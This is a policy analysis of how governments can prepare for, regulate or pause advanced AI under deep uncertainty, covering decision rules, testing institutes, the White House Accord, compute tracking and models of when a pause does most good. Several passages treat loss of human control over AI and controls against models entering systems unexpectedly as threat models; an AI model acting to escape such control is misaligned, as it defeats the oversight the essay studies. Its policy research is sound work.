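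A later rule by Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji allows for milder caution. The decision-maker gives each credible model a weight but adds a penalty for doing badly in any of them. Suppose officials give equal weight to a model with a 5 per cent chance of danger and one with a 50 per cent chance. If late action works poorly, preparation has the lowest average loss, and it remains the best option if they square each model's expected loss before averaging. If they cube the losses instead, which penalises bad results more heavily, restraint becomes slightly better. The choice depends on how much the officials dislike ambiguity, which they cannot learn from evidence about AI.

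### How ambiguity affects timing

Economists have also studied how ambiguity changes the best time to act. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, consider a firm that owns a patent and can build a factory now or wait. The firm judges each plan using the credible probabilities that are least favorable to that plan.

An example with invented numbers illustrates their result. The factory costs 100 and earns 30 this year if the firm builds it now. Next year it earns 150 in a boom or 50 in a slump, which are equally likely, and the interest rate is zero. A firm that waits will build only if there is a boom.

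| Next year's earnings | Value of building now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 150 or 50, with equal chances | 30 | 25 |
| 170 or 30, with equal chances | 30 | 35 |
| 150 or 50, with a chance of boom between 30% and 70% | 10 | 15 |

More risk raises the value of the patent from 30 to 35, because a firm that waits can profit from a bigger boom and avoid a worse slump. Ambiguity lowers its value to 15, because the firm plans for a 30 per cent chance of a boom. In both cases the firm should wait. Ambiguity lowers the value of building now more than it lowers the value of waiting, because building now also exposes the firm to the slump.

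For pollution policy, ambiguity has the opposite effect and favors acting earlier. Asano (2008), in *Precautionary Principle and the Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy under Ambiguity*, studies a government that can pay a fixed, sunk cost to end emissions permanently. The damage from each unit of pollution fluctuates over time, and the government does not know how fast it tends to grow. Asano finds that greater ambiguity lowers the level of damage at which the government should act, whereas Pindyck had found that greater risk raises it. Chen, Funke and Glanemann (2011), in *Dark Clouds or Silver Linings?*, likewise find that ambiguity makes postponing climate policy less attractive.

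Asano attaches a technical condition to the result and shows that the condition holds for pollutants that never decay, but the same proof covers any rate of decay. To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the discount rate is 4 per cent, 2 per cent of the pollutant decays each year, and damage per ton has a yearly volatility of 20 per cent but no average growth. A government that allows for an error of one percentage point either way in the growth rate should act when damage per ton is about 23 per cent lower than if it were sure of the rate. With a known growth rate, raising the volatility to 30 per cent raises the damage per ton at which the government should act by about 38 per cent.

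The worst-case rule leads to earlier action in this model because a government that uses it chooses exactly as it would if it were certain that damage would grow at the fastest credible rate, and anyone who expects more harm should act sooner. The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on the pessimism built into the rule, so it gives a government that rejects the rule no reason to act sooner.

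The factory and pollution results conflict less than they seem to, because in both the decision-maker avoids the more ambiguous course. The firm limits its exposure to unpredictable outcomes by not building the factory, and the government limits its exposure by ending emissions. This suggests caution about AI development, as long as the results of restraint are easier to predict than those of continuing.

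Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, give an example in which that condition fails. An investor can pay 145 for a project worth 100 today, whose value rises or falls by half in each of the next two periods. She discounts the future steeply. If she knows that rises and falls are equally likely, she should wait for two rises before investing. If she knows only that the chance of a rise is either a half or a quarter, she should invest after the first rise, because she can no longer count on a second. Ambiguity speeds up investment here because she knows exactly what the project is worth when she buys it.

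If the project's profits instead remain ambiguous after she has paid, ambiguity can delay the investment. Miao and Wang find the same pattern when a firm decides whether to leave an industry. The firm leaves sooner when its prospects in the industry are ambiguous, and stays longer when what it would get elsewhere is ambiguous.

Restraining AI resembles the firm's exit. A government that distrusts forecasts about continued development has a reason to restrain it sooner. But it may also distrust forecasts of restraint's effects, such as whether rival countries would comply and how much useful research would stop. The pollution models leave out this second doubt because they assume that emissions end for certain at a known price. Preparation fits those models better in one respect, since officials can estimate a testing office's budget quite well, although they can't be sure the office will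 find the danger in time.

Under a more general condition given by Heal and Millner, greater dislike of ambiguity favours a stronger policy when the policy does the most good in the models with the worst outcomes. Restraint meets this condition if dangerous AI is the worst prospect. But if the worst prospect is a war or pandemic that advanced AI could have prevented, restraint would do the least good in that case, and a government that dislikes ambiguity more should restrain AI less.

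Studies in climate economics also differ on the size of the effect. Millner, Dietz and Heal (2013), in *Scientific ambiguity and climate policy*, find that dislike of ambiguity raises the value of cutting emissions, greatly in some plausible cases. But Heal and Millner report that it raises the best carbon tax only slightly in Lemoine and Traeger's model of unknown climate tipping points. Ordinary risk does not always favour delay either. *On the Role of Uncertainty in Timing Environmental Policies* finds that greater volatility speeds up policy when economic and ecological risks are positively correlated.

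These results are a problem for the argument that option value is high because uncertainty is deep. In Miao and Wang's investment model, an investor who has no idea of the true probabilities and plans for the worst sees no value in waiting, because she expects no good news. The same is true in the AI example if the worst case includes the possibility that evidence never arrives. A government that follows the worst-case rule would then end up imposing restraint anyway, and would lose 35 instead of 30 because it had also paid for preparation.

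### Plans that work in several futures

Robust planning is a way to avoid relying on a single forecast or fixating on the worst outcome. In the method Lempert and his colleagues developed, analysts use computers to test a plan in many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They do not have to agree first on how likely each future is.

*AI Preparedness*, published in April 2026 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, applied a simpler version to European policy. The centre's staff had already described five ways AI might develop. In Plateau, progress slows, and in Big AI, a few firms dominate. Arms Race centres on rivalry between the United States and China. In Diplomacy, an accident or strong evidence of danger leads countries to cooperate, and in Takeoff, AI systems automate their own improvement.

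The team began with over forty policies, drawn from its own earlier work and other research. Evaluators judged each policy's urgency, political feasibility, difficulty of implementation and likely performance in the five futures. They also stated how confident they were in recommending each one and voted for their ten favourites. The team kept twenty policies and flagged any that at least three evaluators thought had serious drawbacks in particular futures.

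Several of the twenty policies are forms of preparation. One of the most urgent is to hire AI experts at close to industry pay, since governments need them to carry out all the others. This is good evidence for preparation, because expert staff would be useful whether AI progress stalls or speeds up. But the list also includes special zones for building AI computing centres, which would speed up development. The policies were judged by whether they strengthen Europe's position, so someone whose main aim is to reduce the danger to the world could accept the same five futures and still reject the zones.

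The choice of futures matters just as much. *Advanced AI Futures* (Wolf, 2025) describes five, which differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated control over its development is. The team chose them partly for plausibility and partly to provoke thought. That is reasonable for a workshop, but it means that success in four of the five futures does not imply an 80 per cent chance of success. Leaving a future out also has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

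All five futures involve a significant transformation, according to Centre for Future Generations' *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*. The test therefore cannot show whether the policies would be worthwhile if AI turned out to matter much less. None of the five ends in outright catastrophe either, at least in the summaries that accompany the test. In Takeoff, which comes closest, people struggle to keep control of the systems, but living standards improve dramatically.

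A measure that matters in only one of the five futures is unlikely to pass a test like this. The ability to halt AI development, for example, might be useless in four of them and decisive in the fifth. The Centre for Future Generations openly prefers robust and politically feasible measures to those that suit a particular scenario. That preference makes sense for a list of first steps, but it favours moderate measures from the start, so the list's omission of a halt is weak evidence against having one.

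Testing policies against scenarios that other people have written would help. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates a set from the year before, offers five more. A policy that does well in scenarios from two groups of planners is more likely to be robust, although the groups may overlook the same things if they read the same research.

### Weak and strong precaution

Precautionary principles are an older response to missing probabilities, and they vary greatly in strength. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this principle, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage.

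This principle rules out lack of proof as an excuse for waiting, but it does not require any particular action. Applied to AI, it would prevent a government from refusing to fund a testing office merely because nobody has proved that AI is dangerous. Opponents could still argue that the office costs too much or would not work. The principle is compatible with almost any sensible decision rule, including minimising expected losses. It supports preparation well, because preparation is cheap compared with the possible harm, but it does not directly support a general halt, because people dispute whether a halt would be cost-effective.

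The strong precautionary principle, which demands proof of safety first, resembles the worst-case rule but is stricter, because the worst-case rule also counts the harm that restraint does. Suppose restraint in the earlier example lost 120 instead of 30 if AI proved benign. The worst-case rule would then favor doing nothing, which loses at most 100, but the strong precautionary principle would still require restraint.

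Asano presents his result as an economic foundation for the precautionary principle, and the model does support acting earlier under ambiguity. But even in the model, the government should do nothing while the damage is small enough, and the more it costs to act, the greater the damage should be before it steps in. A strong precautionary principle doesn't allow damage to be weighed against cost in this way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly objects that strong precaution leads to paralysis because every option carries risks. A ban on AI could cause serious harm if it stopped work on a vaccine that people later needed, and nobody can prove in advance that it wouldn't.

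Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas, in *Pollution Control with Uncertain Stock Dynamics*, also use a form of worst-case reasoning and find that the best level of investment in damage control rises with uncertainty. Something similar may hold for measures that limit the harm from AI, such as better defences against cyberattacks. These measures are useful even if other countries keep developing AI, so they avoid some of the ambiguity about what restraint would achieve.

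The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a position between the weak and strong principles, using conditions from John Rawls. On his view, people should plan for the worst realistic outcome only if they lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safest course guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes on the other courses. People lack reliable probabilities for an AI catastrophe, and human extinction is plainly unacceptable. The condition about gains is much harder to meet, because advanced AI might cure diseases that kill millions of people a year. A narrow restriction, such as delaying publication of the most dangerous models' weights, comes closer to meeting it, because the models still available would provide most of the benefits.

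## Building the capacity to respond

In the invented example about preparation, preparing was the best policy under several decision rules, but only if late action worked well. Whether late action works well depends on what officials know by then, who works for them and what the law lets them do. Governments can improve all of this in advance, and few people object to their doing so. As Winter and Bullock point out, OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested a larger role for government testing, and President Trump's AI Action Plan has a section on it. This agreement has produced little federal law. Winter and Bullock complain that people in Washington treat bills to set up a federal testing regime as gestures with no serious chance of passing.

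### What each measure keeps open

Transparency requirements make companies publish information about their models, and reporting requirements make them send information to a government office. Both help a government choose a narrow rule later. Suppose companies' tests show that their models can help with cyberattacks but not with biological weapons. Officials who have seen the results can write a rule that covers only cyberattacks, instead of having to choose between a broad rule and none.

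Outside researchers can check what companies publish, but reports to a government office can include trade secrets and security details. The European Union's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act, calls for a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. California and New York ask for much less. Winter and Bullock also want officials to practise handling such reports, because they expect an agency that first does so in a crisis to make worse decisions and protect companies' secrets less well.

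Audits let a government keep relying on companies' own safety plans. Without an audit, officials who become worried have to either trust a company's published plan or replace it with their own rules. An auditor can tell them whether the plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

Whistleblower protection lets people act on dangers that a company has not disclosed. California's SB 53 protects people who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. Other employees in the state are protected when they report a breach of the law. An engineer who stumbles on a dangerous but legal capability may therefore have no protection. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect employees nationwide who report "substantial and specific" dangers to a government agency, even if nobody has broken a law. EU law has the same gap, since it generally protects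 only those who report violations. The gap matters more under deep uncertainty, because legislators are unlikely to have banned something whose danger nobody foresaw.

Model evaluations allow a government to treat models differently, for instance by asking a company to hold back a single dangerous system. A government without its own testers or independent ones must rely on the developer's claims. But the British institute warned in July 2026 that evaluators who spend too little on computing power may underestimate what a model can do (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

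Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important measure. They want governments to employ more experts than current rules require, so that extra staff are available if officials suddenly have to act. They also suggest a "reserve corps" of people in industry whom the government could call on in an emergency. Definitions that a regulator can update have a narrower purpose. They let the government change which companies or models a rule covers without passing a new law.

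These measures depend on one another, so the option in the main example loses much of its value if any of them is likely to fail. Suppose officials need the right information, staff who understand it and the legal power to respond. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being in place, the option is worth about 8 instead of 16. If the chance of having the legal power is only 30 per cent, the option is worth about 3, less than the 5 that preparation costs. A well-staffed testing office may therefore be a poor investment for a country that never gives anyone the authority to act on the office's findings.

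### How long institutions take to build

The British institute is the best test of the premise that capacity takes years to build, because it started with almost nothing. Computer Weekly traces the institute to April 2023, when the government announced a £100 million taskforce. That June, the science department had one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

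| Date | Time since the announcement | What the team had done |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 5 months | Recruited an advisory board and formed four research partnerships |
| February 2024 | 10 months | Begun testing advanced models before release |
| May 2024 | 13 months | Hired over 30 technical researchers and published its first test results |
| December 2025 | 32 months | Tested over 30 of the most advanced models |
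| March 2026 | 35 months | Grown to over 100 technical staff |

This was a fast start for a government body, though most of the record comes from the team's own progress reports. By May 2024 the institute had also released Inspect, free model-testing software that other organisations now use. In 2025 it ran exercises across government to prepare officials for crises, according to its director's *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). It also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find dozens of weaknesses in their safeguards against biological misuse.

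The team had unusual advantages. The prime minister backed it, and the international AI safety summit he was about to host gave everyone a deadline. Even so, the team, then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. Recruiting them has probably become harder. Bullock mentions that Meta has since offered some researchers ten-figure pay packages.

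The American institute also began in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute. About a year later it published the results of tests it had run with its British counterpart on an unreleased Anthropic model. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign competition.

CAISI has had far less money. It has about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that campaigns for more funding. A third of that is a temporary loan. Britain's AI Security Institute gets £66 million a year. Bullock puts the British budget at ten times the American one, but at $1.30 to the pound it is nearly nine times CAISI's regular funding of $10 million, or about six times the total with the loan.

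IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for basic testing and standards, and $84 million for all the tasks the Action Plan assigns it. The larger sum is about the price of one F-35 fighter. In June 2026 Congress was considering a request to raise CAISI's regular funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal (2026), *NIST Budget Update*. The same request would cut the laboratory programmes of CAISI's parent agency by over $100 million. FedScoop reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, has said it probably needs close to $100 million a year.

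The consequences showed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 turned out to be much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. According to IFP, the government was still largely unprepared after more than a year of warning. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Mythos. The United States already had a testing institute that was more than two years old, so founding an institute early evidently does not guarantee readiness.

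In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release. He had revoked Biden's order on AI safety 17 months earlier, as PPC Land notes. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the new policy but said the administration was having to redo something it had "hastily dismantled", according to O'Brien (2026). Trump's order gave tasks to the Treasury and the security agencies. Later that month, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. If the reports are right, the administration could still learn from CAISI's work, but Congress, the states and outside researchers would learn much less.

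Europe took longer but ended up with stronger powers. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and set up its AI Office in early 2024, with plans for about 140 staff. The Office published the Code of Practice in July 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the Office could enforce the duties on general-purpose models from August 2026, over five years after the proposal. The proposal did not cover these models, so it may be fairer to count from December 2023, when negotiators agreed to include them, but that is still more than two and a half years. Winter and Bullock say the Office struggles to hire experts because recruitment is slow, pay is low and member states press for a balance of nationalities.

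The British institute, by contrast, gets access to models through agreements with their developers. In May 2024 it noted that Britain had introduced no new AI legislation. Its researchers can discover that a model is dangerous, but those agreements don't give the institute the power to keep the model off the market.

The lead time depends on what a government is building. Britain needed less than a year to assemble a team that could start testing, and about three years for the team to reach its present size. Governments can put legal powers in place quickly if those powers impose few requirements. California's SB 53, for example, took effect three months after Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025. The EU's broader powers took much longer. America's experience suggests that a government can lose capacity faster than it builds it.

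This weakens Winter and Bullock's premise for a first testing team, but less than it may seem. At the pace METR measured, a government might have only about a year between the first clear warning and the danger. Even if it moved as fast as Britain did at its fastest, its first testers would be in place just before the year ended, with no experience and probably no legal power. A government that can't do everything at once should therefore prioritize what takes longest, which on this evidence is getting legal authority and experienced staff.

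### What the measures cost developers

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would impose only negligible burdens on AI companies. Their best evidence is the response to the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule. When the government asked for comments, the companies that would have had to report did not object to the basic idea. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often, and stressed that officials must keep the information secure. The conservatives who objected did so mainly because the rule relied on the Defense Production Act.

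Complying with a transparency law involves more than five companies sending an email every few months, since somebody has to test the models and describe the security measures. But most leading developers already do much of this for their own purposes, and California and New York ask large developers for safety documents similar to those the companies were already publishing voluntarily. The extra cost of a transparency law is therefore mostly legal review, plus whatever a company would have saved by lowering its standards later.

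State laws are gradually becoming more demanding. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The New York law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. That is less than 0.2 per cent of any covered company's revenue, so companies would probably worry more about damage to their reputation. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Illinois was the first state to enact such a requirement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

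Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer needs 30 people to write frameworks, investigate incidents and deal with auditors, at $500,000 each. The total, $15 million, would be 3 per cent of revenue for a company that has just crossed the $500 million threshold, and 0.03 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. On these figures, the rules would barely affect the largest laboratories but could be a real burden for a company just large enough to fall under them. Different deadlines and definitions in each state would add to the burden without giving any government more information.

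Developers' reactions are mixed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Most leading Western developers signed the EU Code, but Google warned as it signed that the Code and the AI Act could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and said that other parts would harm innovation.

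These reactions are imperfect evidence about cost. A large company may welcome a duty that it can easily afford and a smaller rival can't, and a company that dislikes regulation has reason to exaggerate its burden. xAI's choice is better evidence, because the company rejected much of the Code but still accepted the part closest to what Winter and Bullock recommend. On the whole, their claim seems right for transparency and incident reporting at the largest developers. They concede that audits are somewhat more burdensome, and that badly designed reporting or whistleblower rules could harm innovation or help employees leave with trade secrets.

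The main risk to innovation is delay. A company can keep developing and selling its models during an annual audit. If it has to pass an audit before each release, the audit holds the product back and becomes a form of restraint. America's new review of unreleased models is close to being a restraint of this kind. It is officially voluntary, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system.

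### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord is not enforceable in court, and Trump described it as "morally binding".

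The Accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Some of the controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

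These steps may well make the companies safer, but they add little to the government's capacity. The companies will employ the new safety teams and hire the auditors, and their boards will receive the compliance reviews. No official gains a right to see a model or an audit report. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that the Accord leaves the companies free to decide the scope and scale of their oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Even companies that want stronger rules cannot tell from the Accord what a competitor's auditor will examine.

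The Accord could still help indirectly. Auditing advanced AI is a young profession, and Illinois will need enough competent auditors by 2028. If six large companies start hiring them now, more people will learn the work before a law depends on it. Officials will also be able to hold the companies to their published timetables. Basu notes that the text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so it does not rule out a stricter regime. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start".

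Voluntary arrangements can be much more useful to a government when its own staff take part. The British institute has tested over 30 models without any legal right to access them, and its researchers keep what they learned even if a company later withdraws. DSIT (2026), the department that houses the institute, reports that it now has access agreements with the major developers. America's voluntary review of unreleased models could build expertise in the same way and so contribute more than the Accord. But by mid-October the administration had not published the framework for the review. Conner writes that this left unclear which models the review would cover and whether companies may still share them with foreign governments. If the administration forbids such sharing, the British institute could lose much of its usefulness.

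Voluntary access is therefore a good way for a government to start learning, but it is a poor basis for action. A company has the most reason to stop cooperating when a test threatens a valuable product, which is also when the government most needs the result.

### Does preparation suit the industry?

Critics who want binding rules can reasonably suspect that preparation is a way to delay those rules. It lets a government look active while companies keep building much as before, and since there is always more to learn, the time for rules may never come. The Accord gives this suspicion some support. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the launch, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility"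 for safety, and Basu reports that Sacks treated the matter as settled.

Winter and Bullock write that it would be unacceptable to leave decisions about the risks and benefits of transformative AI to companies that put their shareholders first. They also want legislatures to start reforming liability law as soon as possible, so that a company whose model harms people has to pay for it. They think transparency and reporting laws make later regulation better because the people who write and enforce it will be better informed. Bullock adds that companies, too, may prefer a competent regulator to hasty rules from an alarmed and unprepared government.

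That reply explains why preparation and binding rules are compatible, but not why the rules would follow. State law offers some evidence that they can follow. California began with transparency and incident reports, New York set a shorter deadline for the reports, and Illinois added compulsory audits, all within about ten months. At least in these states, light duties have not stopped legislators from passing heavier ones. But the sequence is short, and none of the three laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

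Legislators who share the worry could commit to a decision in advance by using the trigger rules that Winter and Bullock favour. For instance, a law could replace reporting duties with compulsory outside testing once a model passes a certain level of skill at cyberattacks. Companies would then know what to expect, and officials could not postpone the question indefinitely by asking for another study. But someone has to choose the trigger under the same uncertainty that made preparation attractive, so a regulator should be able to revise it.

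### Could private governance do the work?

A different criticism is that governments need not build much capacity, because private bodies could do most of the work. Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, has argued that AI governance should rely on private mechanisms at least as much as on government regulation. He has proposed that the government certify private regulators and that AI companies choose whether to sign up with one. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar "regulatory market". The regulators would compete for clients by being quicker and more efficient than a government agency.

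Winter and Bullock see much to like in private regulators, which can pay higher salaries, change their rules faster and adopt AI tools more easily than a ministry can. For now, they would have public institutions mostly help private bodies coordinate and share information. That could include assuring AI companies that exchanging certain safety findings will not break competition law. Several states have considered bills to create independent verification organisations, and Winter and Bullock would support a well-designed one.

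They reply that both proposals rely on a highly competent government office to license the private regulators and revoke the licences of bad ones. This is a strong answer, because without such an office the market could reward lax regulators, which companies have an obvious reason to prefer. Only an official who can judge an AI model for herself will notice that a popular regulator has been approving dangerous ones. The Accord has a weaker form of the same problem, since the companies pick their own auditors and nobody licenses those auditors.

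Even so, an office that rechecks one private evaluation in five needs fewer testers than one that evaluates every model itself. Private governance could therefore lower the cost of preparation and partly offset governments' difficulty in hiring. It would shorten the lead time less, because the supervisors would still need experience, access and a law that lets them revoke a licence.

Private bodies also cannot compel anyone. Winter and Bullock imagine a group of companies that agrees on an excellent safety standard, perhaps better than any government could have written. If one member abandons the standard to make billions of dollars, the others can expel it but cannot make it comply. A government can, if its legislature has already given it that power.

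## Keeping the ability to slow down or stop

A legal power over one company is not enough to slow AI development as a whole, because other companies and countries can carry on. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, as Muhammad Amir recounts in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and it noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that worried officials.

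Preparation may therefore not keep every option open. A government could spend five years learning to judge AI models, only to find that it can no longer slow their development. To avoid this, it would also need to be able to stop development, even before it knows whether it will want to.

### What a later slowdown would need

Officials would first have to know who is training what. Large training runs use many chips and a lot of electricity, so most proposals start by tracking computing power. But tracking becomes less reliable as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A monitoring system that covered only larger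 runs would have missed most of these models, including some that were the best in the world when they were released.

The same report describes three models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic had not released. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best public one. Outsiders learned this because Anthropic chose to publish a chart, so a government that watches only product launches will be months behind.

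A slowdown also depends on keeping model weights secure. If a rival steals the leader's best model, the leader loses its head start in capability, and a pause no longer limits what the rival can do. The rival may still advance slowly from there if it has few chips. Stolen research methods would help it with every later model as well.

If several countries agree to slow down, each needs a way to check that the others are complying. The most detailed scheme is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and all training would take place in audited facilities.

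As Amir points out, nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor, but the inspectors in Plan A would mostly inspect buildings and hardware, which are easier to find. A more serious difficulty is that inspectors may struggle to tell safety research, which a pause would normally allow, from research that makes AI more capable. Inspection can also reveal secrets that a country has good military reasons to keep. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this is one reason arms control agreements are rare.

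Finally, rivals have to stop too. This is easiest when only two or three countries can build the most advanced systems, and it becomes harder as chips and expertise spread. Unlike knowledge, chips wear out and need replacing, so a government that has lost track of them can start again with the next generation.

### When a pause would do the most good

The ability to stop is most valuable if it exists when stopping would help most. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work out when that is by modeling a laboratory that divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable, and researching safety. The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

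At full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, defined here as an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses for illustration. A model is dangerous as long as it runs, and each step to a stronger model adds further danger. Safety research reduces both dangers, and its results also protect later models.

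A month's pause therefore has a benefit and a cost:

net benefit = (safety knowledge gained × danger still ahead) − danger of standing still

The formula measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to an H of 1.386. At the start of the period, a month of safety research at the usual level adds 0.086 units of knowledge, which removes about 8 per cent of all later danger. Pausing for that month adds only 0.002 to H, because the current model is not yet very dangerous. The net benefit is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. This benefit falls over time and becomes negative just before month 16, when the model in use is itself a serious danger and little later danger remains to be prevented.

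On these assumptions, the best time to pause is at the beginning. A 12-month pause that moves the laboratory's research computing into safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. Gan also tests two possible reasons to wait: stronger models might be better at safety research, and lessons from weak models might not apply to strong ones.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies by the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
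|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when both changes occur together, and even then it lowers the risk by just three percentage points. The wait also has to end well before the danger peaks. Progress in the model accelerates so much that the second half of the rise in capability and three-quarters of the danger come in the last three months.

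This counts against waiting until the danger is obvious. The pause does the most good while the models in use are still fairly safe and there is little alarming evidence to persuade anyone. A government that started building the ability to impose a pause only once the evidence was convincing would probably miss the best time to use it.

Gan also asks whether a regulator can promise both that the danger in any month will stay below a ceiling and that no milestone will arrive more than a year late. The ceiling is roughly 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, running the final model would create about 57 times the permitted danger, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If all computing power is devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the full reduction takes about 17 months. That fits within the 30 months available, but developing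 the AI also requires computing power.

Gan's solution is to spend the first year on safety alone and then follow the original development path a year late. By then, computing power will have grown fourfold, so the same research will need only an eighth of the laboratory's chips instead of half, and the laboratory can use the rest to continue the safety work. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. Below 57 per cent, no policy can keep both. At 69 per cent, the plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Customers also get no service until month 30, so they lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

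A promise of this kind can rule out pauses that would otherwise be sensible. In the case where the best start is month 9.2, a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month allows a 12-month pause only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause doesn't produce enough useful knowledge to protect the final models, and a later one begins after the laboratory has broken the ceiling.

All these results depend on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan derives an estimate from another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that independent risk assessments and a government cap would cut the risk to about 40 per cent, and treats that regime as equivalent to a one-year pause. If safety research achieved nothing, permanently limiting the share of computing power used for development would raise the risk, by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's main example, because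 people would live with each dangerous model for longer. Anyone arguing for an early pause therefore also has reason to find out soon whether safety research works.

### How long a pause can hold

Growth in computing power makes it easier for a laboratory to resume after a pause, but also easier for a rival to cheat during one. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds a rival country to the same model, six months behind the leader. The rival advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader discovers.

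If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it approaches, and has to rely on its own slower research. It therefore needs more than six months to catch up. When research speeds are constant, the time it needs is

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own progress when the leader stops, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If u is 3.9 and δ is 0.132, the follower needs 12 months, twice its original lag.

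A leader can therefore pause alone for up to 12 months without losing its position. But that figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Gan infers from it that 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

An agreement in which both countries stop can last longer, but only while each can catch the other cheating in time to respond. During the pause both keep adding chips, and computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power from the first day. Although the visible gap between the countries stays the same throughout, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two years.

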